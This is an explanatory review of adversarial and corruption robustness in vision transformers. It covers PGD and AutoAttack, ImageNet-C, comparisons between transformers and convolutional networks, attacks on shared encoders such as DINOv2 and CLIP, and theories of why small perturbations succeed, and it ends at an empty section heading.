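# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers, and whether fine-tuning can make them resistant to input perturbations

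## What is a vision transformer, and what counts as a small perturbation?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network for images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and combines information across the vectors through an operation called attention. A final layer then assigns the image to a class. Developers usually train a ViT once on a very large collection of images and then adapt it to a particular job, such as sorting medical scans or processing images for a system that answers questions about photographs.

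Vision transformers are accurate on ordinary photographs, but small changes to an image can easily mislead them. A change computed for this purpose can flip the predicted class while being too small for a person to notice. Unintended changes such as blur, fog and sensor noise also cause errors. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on altered images. Whether that works depends heavily on the type of alteration and how the damage is measured, so definitions matter more here than usual.

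### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer by applying the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Its ViT-B/16 model ("B" for the base size, 16 for the side of a patch in pixels) has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue intensity for every pixel.

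The network divides the image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. It flattens each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, the linear embedding. This produces a token, the vector that the rest of the network works on. Tokens in the base model also happen to have 768 entries, but the large model turns the same patches into tokens with 1,024 entries.

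The tokens don't yet encode where each patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to each token. It also puts an extra token, the CLS token, at the front, bringing the total to 197. The CLS token starts with the same value for every image and is used to collect a summary for the classifier.

They now pass through 12 identical-looking layers, each with its own learned weights, and each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention runs in 12 parallel copies called heads. In each head, every token yields three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, a query, a key and a value, through multiplication by learned matrices. Stack these for all 197 tokens into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the head computes

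$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V,\qquad D_h=64.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a similarity score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token then receives an average of all the value vectors, weighted by its row. The network joins the outputs of the 12 heads into vectors of 768 numbers and multiplies them by one more matrix to mix them.

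The feed-forward step treats each token separately. It expands the token from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function (GELU), and shrinks the result back to 768. Both steps add their output to what came in instead of replacing it, an arrangement called a residual connection. Write $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens entering layer $\ell$, MSA for the multi-head attention, MLP for the feed-forward step and LN for layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard mean and spread. The layer is then

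$$z'_{\ell}=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_{\ell}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{\ell}))+z'_{\ell}.$$

After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the CLS token, and a linear classifier maps its 768 numbers to one score, called a logit, for each class. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

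Two properties of this chain affect robustness: attention is global from the start, and the whole chain is differentiable. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, whereas a convolutional network, the older design, combines only neighbouring pixels in its early layers. A change to one patch can therefore reach every token after a single layer, by an amount that depends on how sensitive the attention weights are to their inputs. Because the chain is differentiable, training can calculate how the error changes with each parameter. The same calculation, applied to the pixels, gives the direction in which to change each of the 150,528 colour values to increase the error.

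### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values. Supervised pretraining uses labeled images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and a Google collection of 303 million images. When pretrained on only the 1.3 million images of ordinary ImageNet, their models scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size, but with the larger collections they matched or beat them. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. For instance, it can hide some patches of an image and train the network to predict them. An early version of this method gave ViT-B/16 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points above training from scratch and 4 points below supervised pretraining. Later methods such as masked autoencoders and DINO developed self-supervised pretraining much further. Image-text pretraining uses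 captions. CLIP, the best-known example, trains an image network and a text network together so that each picture's vector is close to its caption's vector. The image network can then be used as a vision encoder, a network that supplies vectors to other models or classifiers.

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on the task of interest. The developer replaces the old classifier with a new linear layer whose weights all start at zero, so that every class begins equally likely. Full fine-tuning then updates all the parameters, linear probing updates only the new layer, and parameter-efficient methods change or add a small share of parameters. Developers often switch to larger images for fine-tuning. A 384-by-384-pixel image contains 576 patches of the same size as before, and the model has to interpolate its position vectors to cover them. Fine-tuning is attractive because it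 takes much less computation than pretraining. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimate that pretraining the large ViT on ImageNet-21k took roughly 30 days on a standard eight-core cloud machine, while fine-tuning on a collection of pet photographs took 500 training steps. If fine-tuning could make a model robust, nobody would have to repeat the pretraining for that purpose.

### What the attacker may do

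An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make the model fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition. For an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image $z$ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The threat model consists of the set of permitted changes and what the attacker knows.

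Distance usually means one of three norms of the change $\delta = z - x$. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, the l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance), and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to fine-tune for robustness, tests its models at budgets it describes as standard, which are 4/255 for l-infinity, 2.0 for l2 and 75 for l1, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Some arithmetic for a 224 by 224 image makes these budgets easier to picture. A "step" below is one of the 255 steps between black and full intensity.

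| Norm | Budget | If the attacker changes all 150,528 values equally | If the attacker concentrates the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4/255 | 4 steps each | still 4 steps at most |
| l2 | 2.0 | about 1.3 steps each | 4 values, each from 0 to 255 |
| l1 | 75 | about 0.13 steps each | 75 values, each from 0 to 255 |

None of these sets contains another. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 4 steps has an l2 length of about 6.1, three times the l2 budget. Turning a single black pixel white stays within the l2 and l1 budgets but far exceeds the l-infinity limit. A model could well resist one kind of perturbation and fail against another, so calling it "robust" means little without a stated norm and budget.

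Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows about the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's structure and all its weights. A black-box attacker lacks that access, but may query the model with chosen images and study its outputs, or compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. White-box access is a more realistic assumption for vision transformers than it may seem, since many of the popular pretrained models are public downloads, and an attacker who guesses which one a product uses already has most of the weights.

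Two percentages summarise a model's performance. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under attack within a stated threat model. In practice, robust accuracy is measured with a particular attack, which can miss adversarial examples that exist. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a better attack may lower it.

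### Projected gradient descent

The attack behind most of these figures is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the standard benchmark attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its central place in the field. Write $L$ for the loss, the number that training tries to make small, $\theta$ for the parameters and $y$ for the correct label. One step of the l-infinity version is

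$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign, moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction, then applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge.

Follow a single colour value of 120, on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 4/255. It may go no lower than 116 and no higher than 124, whatever the gradient. Let the step size be 1, the choice in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which used an earlier attack of the same kind. If the gradient is positive each time, the value moves to 121, 122, 123 and 124. A fifth step would take it to 125. The projection, in the form that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*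 (2019) gives, computes

$$\min\{255,\;120+4,\;\max\{0,\;120-4,\;125\}\}=124,$$

and the value stays where it was. If the sign flips at the next step, it drops to 123. The 0 and the 255 in the formula keep the result a valid colour, so a value that starts at 2 has only the range from 0 to 6. The same thing happens to the other 150,527 values at once, and because each new gradient comes from the already altered image, the steps can correct one another.

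PGD often starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images from two collections of small pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which was a conjecture and not a proof. (They also made PGD the inner part of a training method, which fits the parameters to the perturbed images.)

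The conjecture depends on the model having informative gradients. Croce and Hein showed how plain PGD can fail without them. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and for a very confident model the computer rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the model looks robust. When Croce and Hein divided one published defence's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, PGD found many more adversarial examples. PGD's earlier failure was a case of gradient masking, in which an attack fails even though damaging perturbations exist.

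Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in response. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these uses a loss unaffected by such rescaling. The other two are FAB, another white-box attack, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%.

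### Common corruptions, and two kinds of damage

Nobody aims a common corruption at a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test for them, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
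- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of image corruption at five severities each, which makes 75 test conditions. It also includes one extra type in each of its four categories for development work, so some later papers count 19 types.

To compute their summary score, the mean corruption error, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities of a corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet (a convolutional network from 2012), and average the ratios over the 15 types. Lower is better. A ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but scored 76.7 on corrupted ones, so corruption removed much of its advantage.

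"Small" describes some of these images only loosely. Fog can shift colour values by far more than 4 steps, and *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because it alters the pictures too drastically. ImageNet-C has no norm-based budget, and its corruptions are comparatively mild because they are not tailored to the model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a range of corruptions, and contrast it with adversarial robustness, which measures the worst case. A model can score very well on one measure and zero on the other. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a classifier $f$, the average-case quantity is the probability that $f(c(x))=y$ for a randomly drawn corruption $c$. The worst-case quantity is 1 if $f(x+\delta)=y$ for every permitted $\delta$, and 0 otherwise.

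A simplified calculation shows why adversarial changes can have a much larger effect than random ones of the same size. Suppose a class score were a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values, with all weights equal in size. If an attacker moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the effects on the score all add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical total effect is smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of 150,528. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they do show the same pattern. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) fitted a new classifier on top of a frozen ViT-B/16 for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The resulting models were notably robust to Gaussian noise but highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

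The literature tends not to distinguish clearly between adversarial perturbations and corruptions such as blur and noise. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tune ViT-B/16 on images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise and call this adversarial training, although neither filter depends on the model. It is clearer to reserve "adversarial fine-tuning" for training on perturbations computed against the current model, and to call training on blur, noise and similar changes "corruption fine-tuning". Higher accuracy on blurred photographs is useful, but it is an average-case gain and doesn't show how the same model would perform against PGD at 4/255.

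## How badly do small perturbations hurt pretrained vision transformers?

A vision transformer not trained for robustness loses nearly all its accuracy when an attacker can change each colour value by a few steps. Researchers now broadly agree on this. In 2021 and 2022 they were still debating whether transformers were at least more robust than convolutional networks.

### The dispute of 2021 and 2022

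In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked publicly available ImageNet models on 1,000 test images. Their l-infinity budgets let each colour value change by at most 0.001 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.25 to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of images that six of the models still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Swin is a transformer that confines attention to local windows, ResNeXt-50 is a relative of ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design features from transformers.

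| Model | Type | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 79.2 | 46.6 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | transformer | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | convolutional | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

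ViT-S/16 and ResNeXt-50 have the same clean accuracy, but at the smallest perturbation budget the transformer keeps 48.1% accuracy and the convolutional network 13.2%. Shao and colleagues concluded that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and attributed this to transformers' lower reliance on fine, high-frequency detail.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reached a similar overall conclusion using 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. They compared plain ViTs, hybrids that add modules for local detail, and three convolutional networks. Under AutoAttack, averaged over budgets of 1, 2 and 4/255, the small ViT was the most robust. The detailed results are more mixed. Under PGD at 1/255, the small ViT again did best, but the ResNets did better than ViT-B/16.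 At 4/255, PGD made ViT-B/16 misclassify 99.5% of the images and ResNet-50 98.7%. When an attack succeeded on every image for every model, as one that alters only a few pixels did, they compared the models by how much the attack had to distort the image, which is a reasonable measure but not the same as robust accuracy.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) came to the opposite conclusion, that vision transformers offer no additional security against an attacker who knows the weights. Mahmood and colleagues ran six white-box attacks on ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are convolutional networks pretrained on large image collections in the same way as ViTs. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.062 (about 16/255), PGD and three other iterative attacks reduced all seven models to 0% accuracy, including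 a ViT-L/16 with 85.4% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the two strongest attacks also reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of about 8/255.

Most of the contradiction comes from the different perturbation budgets. Mahmood and colleagues allowed changes 62 times as large as the smallest in the table above. Shao and colleagues also measured roughly zero accuracy for every model at 0.01, the largest budget in the table. So the claim that transformers are more robust applies to perturbations of about one step or less. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the picture at the model's own resolution would erase a quarter-step change. The 35-point gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNeXt-50 is a real difference in sensitivity, but it's hard to see how it would protect anyone.

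The ranking also depends on the strength of the attack. Under PGD with 40 steps at 0.001, Swin-S kept 40.0% and ResNeXt-50 kept 28.2%. Under AutoAttack the order reversed, with Swin-S at 7.9% and ResNeXt-50 at 13.2%. ViT-S/16 fell much less, from 55.4% to 48.1%. Aldahdooh and colleagues used a rather weak PGD of at most ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a colour value reaches its limit only if the gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. Single-step attacks are even less informative. When Mahmood and colleagues took one gradient step at 16/255, the largest Big Transfer model, a convolutional network, kept 60.9% and ViT-B/16 kept only 23.1%. PGD reduced both to zero.

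Shao and colleagues also compared the networks using randomised smoothing, which doesn't depend on finding a strong enough attack. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image, here followed by a denoising step, then classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation within a certain l2 distance can change the vote's outcome. At a distance of 0.5, a quarter of the l2 budget that later work treats as standard, the vote was both correct and guaranteed for 39.7% of images with ViT-S/16, 34.8% with ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% with ResNet-50. The transformer did best, but the guarantee applies to the whole voting system, not the network alone. These percentages also depend on how well the network classifies images that have been randomly noised and then denoised, which is an average-case ability.

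### Training recipe or architecture?

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argued that the early comparisons were unfair. They typically compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a ViT-B with 86 million, and the two models differed in training data, training length and augmentations (random alterations of the training images). Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data, and clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, the transformer's accuracy fell to 22.1% and the convolutional network's to 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%.

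With size and data matched, the gap was about 4 points. The comparison still wasn't perfectly even, because DeiT-S kept its own optimiser and strong augmentations, without which it overfits. Bai and colleagues then trained both models from scratch on adversarial images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, ResNet-50 reached 26.4% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 35.5%. But ResNet-50 also reached 35.5% when they replaced its activation function with GELU, the smoother one that transformers use. Changing the augmentation also removed the transformer's lead against attacks confined to patches of the image.

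Shao and colleagues defend the other approach. They argue that it is fairer to take each model as its designers tuned it, because a common recipe might suit some architectures better than others. That comparison is useful for choosing between finished models, but isolating the effect of attention requires holding everything else constant. Shao and colleagues' own results suggest that factors other than attention matter a great deal. They included a ViT-B/16 that its developers had trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for parameters around which the loss stays low. It kept 59.8% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.001, against 39.8% for the ordinary ViT-B/16, even though the two models share an architecture and the more robust one had no large-scale pretraining.

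More pretraining data doesn't seem to explain the transformers' lead either. Two convolutional networks in the same comparison were pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet, but kept only 6.5% and 8.1% at 0.001, while a small ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet alone kept 14.3%. Shao and colleagues concluded that pretraining on clean images, in its current form, doesn't make a model more resistant to attack.

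Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S scored 9.9 points better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a test of robustness to image corruptions, even without extra pretraining data. By changing one ingredient at a time, they attributed most of the transformer's advantage on unfamiliar images to its self-attention architecture. Newer convolutional networks then caught up. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared the best models of both kinds under distribution shift, meaning test images that differ systematically from the training images. They found ConvNeXt as robust as the leading transformers and sometimes more so, with no clear winner overall. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports convolutional networks that beat transformers on such images after some design changes. These results are consistent with ConvNeXt's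 poor showing in the AutoAttack table, because tests of distribution shift don't search for the worst case.

### Encoders that tolerate blur and fail under attack

Many developers now start from a general-purpose vision encoder and add a small task-specific part, called a head. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, tested this setup with DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder. They trained heads to name the objects in a photograph, label every pixel (segmentation), estimate depth, and retrieve pictures of the same building. They then altered the test images. The results below are for the small version of DINOv2, and the PGD attack had a budget of 3/255.

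| Change to the image | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) | Depth error (lower is better) | Retrieval precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 | 79.26 | 0.55 | 84.46 |
| Blur | 94.50 | 76.14 | 0.65 | 84.91 |
| JPEG compression | 94.63 | 78.56 | 0.57 | 84.62 |
| Greyscale | 94.36 | 78.71 | 0.59 | 83.84 |
| Rotation | 82.57 | 59.49 | 1.16 | 28.55 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.41 | 0.46 |

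Blur, JPEG compression and greyscale lower classification accuracy by at most about half a point, while PGD reduces it to zero. The size of the change doesn't explain the difference, since greyscale, like fog, can shift colour values by far more than 3 steps. Belousov and colleagues also compared the CLS token before and after each change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On the classification images, the similarity was 0.98 after JPEG compression and 0.88 after blur, but 0.2 after PGD. On the building photographs, it was −0.62 after PGD, which means the token's vector pointed more against its original direction than along it.

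The tolerance has limits, since rotation cut retrieval precision by about two thirds. The JPEG setting, quality 85, is mild, although in a related test by the same group, quality 50 also lowered DINOv2's classification accuracy by only half a point. Neither test covers the noise, fog or snow of ImageNet-C. The PGD row combines four attacks, each computed against one task's own loss, so it doesn't show that a single altered image would make all four heads fail.

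In two studies, processing images before classification did not reliably protect vision transformers from adversarial perturbations, even though the encoder copes well with compression and blur. Aldahdooh and colleagues tried it on their ImageNet classifiers. After PGD at 4/255, JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's error from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 99.5% to 90.2%. When the attack took the possible processing into account, the errors after compression were 85.4% and 94.8%, respectively. To protect DINOv2, Belousov and colleagues used a stronger method, a diffusion model that adds noise to the image and then removes it. With little noise, clean accuracy was unharmed, but accuracy on attacked images recovered to only 46.3% for PGD and 2.2% for an attack designed to survive transformations. Heavy noise disrupted the perturbations but reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.89%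 to 80.60%.

The pretraining method makes some difference. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised methods with ordinary supervised training, mostly on ResNet-50. The supervised model's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to an average of 34.5% across several attacks, some computed for each image and some using one fixed perturbation for a whole dataset. MoCoV3, which trains the network to give two altered views of a picture similar vectors, dropped from 74.6% to 40.5%. Çağatan and colleagues describe self-supervised models as generally more robust on ImageNet, but DINO lost the same share of its accuracy as the supervised model, and SwAV lost slightly more.

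Only DINO and MoCoV3 had transformer versions to test, and the transformers lost less accuracy than the ResNet for DINO but more for MoCoV3. DINO lost 55% of its clean accuracy with a ResNet and 42% with a ViT-B. MoCoV3 lost 46% with a ResNet, 61% with a ViT of similar size and 51% with the larger ViT-B. These results are hard to reconcile with any general ranking of architectures. The remaining accuracy also doesn't show that these encoders withstand strong attacks. A single perturbation that has to work on every image is much weaker than one computed for a specific image, and averaging over both kinds hides the worst case.

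### Attacking the encoder without knowing the task

A shared encoder creates a further risk because an attacker may not need to know what the finished product does. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) computes perturbations that push the encoder's output away from its original value, without using any head. The root-mean-square change was limited to about 1% of the colour range, or roughly 2.5 steps.

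For the small DINOv2, disturbing the patch tokens reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and segmentation overlap from 81.4% to 11.6%. Disturbing only the CLS token did slightly less damage, reducing accuracy to 7.9% and overlap to 19.2%. An attack aimed at the segmentation head harmed segmentation the most (9.2%) but left classification at 40.6%. So an attack that ignores the task does nearly as much damage to any one task as an attack aimed at it, and more damage across several. A larger encoder helped only a little. With the biggest DINOv2 (about 1.1 billion parameters), retrieval precision on the easiest queries still fell from 85.2% to 7.4%.

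Image-text encoders are vulnerable too. CLIP can classify pictures without task-specific training by matching them to written class names, and the attack lowered its accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked SigLIP, the image encoder inside PaliGemma, a model that writes captions and answers questions about pictures. The attack didn't use PaliGemma's much larger language model. The score for caption quality fell from 131.4 to 16.4, and typical captions described things that weren't in the picture. Accuracy on questions about numbers fell from 72.5% to 38.7%. The fall was smaller on yes/no questions, from 95.9% to 76.0%, but guessing alone gets many of those right.

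All of this assumes the attacker has the encoder the product uses. Perturbations transfer much less reliably to a different encoder. In Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet tests, perturbations computed on a Big Transfer model fooled ViT-L/16 in 11.8% of cases, and perturbations computed on ViT-L/16 fooled the Big Transfer model in 34.3%. Combining the two kinds of model gave good protection against black-box attackers, but not against an attacker who had the weights of both. Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer between self-supervised encoders was also moderate and inconsistent, though somewhat more likely between different sizes of the same family. They add that their perturbations become less effective when the image is resized or flipped, which limits the practical danger.

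Products often use a fine-tuned copy of a public encoder, so Pulfer and colleagues also computed perturbations on three original encoders and applied them to fine-tuned versions. MAE (masked autoencoders), MSN and DINOv2 are all self-supervised. LoRA is a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, here in the attention layers. The table shows classification accuracy on perturbed images from ten ImageNet classes.

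| Encoder | Original encoder (%) | After LoRA fine-tuning (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Perturbations computed on a public pretrained model still work on a LoRA-tuned version of it, because the two models remain similar enough. Full fine-tuning changes the weights more, and most of those perturbations then fail. This protects the model only against attackers who have just the public version, since anyone who obtains the fine-tuned weights can use them to compute new perturbations.

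## Why does a small change to the image grow inside the network?

A PGD perturbation of 3/255 changes each colour value by about 1% of its range. Yet on photographs of buildings, it turned DINOv2's CLS token more than 90 degrees from its original direction. Researchers have proposed several causes for this growth and support them with different kinds of evidence. Some prove upper bounds on how much a layer can amplify a change, but the actual amplification may be far smaller. Others report correlations between robustness and some property of the network. Interventions are more informative because they alter one part of the model or its training data and then measure robustness again, but they can mislead if they also change other things.

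### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose one unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights $w$ of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign gets

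$$w^{\top}(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w))=w^{\top}x+\epsilon mn.$$

The l-infinity budget $\epsilon$ for each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but its effect on a weighted sum grows with the number of inputs $n$. The first step of a vision transformer computes such sums. In ViT-B/16, each entry of a token combines 768 colour values, so a budget of 4/255 can shift one entry by about 12 times the average absolute weight. The attacker can't push all 768 entries of a token to their limits at once, but only needs to move the ones that later layers respond to.

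Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget would increase it more. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable. The step raised a linear classifier's error at telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits. Training the same kind of network on random noise of that size only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on gradient-sign perturbations reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise rarely exposes the network to the harmful direction.

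In vision transformers, linearity seems to explain the start of the damage but not all of it. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, fine-tuned a ViT-B on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and it reached 91.1% accuracy on clean images. One gradient-sign step of 2/255 lowered accuracy to 46.6%, a step twice as large lowered it to 39.9%, and AutoAttack at 2/255 lowered it to 2.1%. If the network were close to linear over that range, the single 2/255 step would have done nearly as much damage as AutoAttack, and doubling it would have lowered accuracy by far more than 7 points. The gradient's direction must therefore change noticeably within a perturbation of 2/255.

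### Features that predict the label but break easily

The linear argument explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the data. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see and that an attacker can easily reverse.

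They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0.$$

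A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but not the second.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one measurement averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. On its own, it gives the right class about 84% of the time. A second measurement averages only +0.03 and −0.03, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 300. A typical image of the first class then scores 1 + 9 = 10. Lowering the second measurement by 0.06 takes the score to −8 and flips the decision, whereas lowering the first by 0.06 reduces the score by only 0.06. The classifier relies mostly on the second measurement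 because it is the best evidence available, but an attacker can reverse that evidence with a change that stays within the allowed limit.

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, chosen at random, and then labelled the image with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might be labelled as a ship. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the perturbations connected the training images to their new labels, so the perturbations must have contained features that also predict the classes of real photographs.

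The perturbation may also nudge robust features slightly towards the new label, and the network could learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues largely addressed this possibility with a second version of the experiment, in which they gave every image of a class the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible content would then do worse than guessing on the real test set, yet accuracy was still 43.7%, and 64.4% on a simplified version of ImageNet. They also ran the opposite experiment, using an adversarially trained model to build images that mostly kept its robust features. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. Because these experiments change the data but not the training method, they are strong evidence that non-robust features are one cause.

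Non-robust features aren't the only cause, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim they are. They mention another researcher's adversarial examples, which contain nothing useful for a new network to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. The distinction between robust and non-robust features is also less clear than the definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features that are artefacts of a dataset from those entangled with visible, meaningful patterns. Removing the entangled ones could also remove some legitimate evidence.

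These relabelling experiments predate vision transformers, so applying them to ViTs takes some inference. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from those images were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the ResNet-50, which fits the idea that perturbations transfer when models share non-robust features. If so, the modest transfer that Mahmood and colleagues measured between ViT-L/16 and a large convolutional network suggests that the two models rely on partly different features.

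### How much can attention amplify a change?

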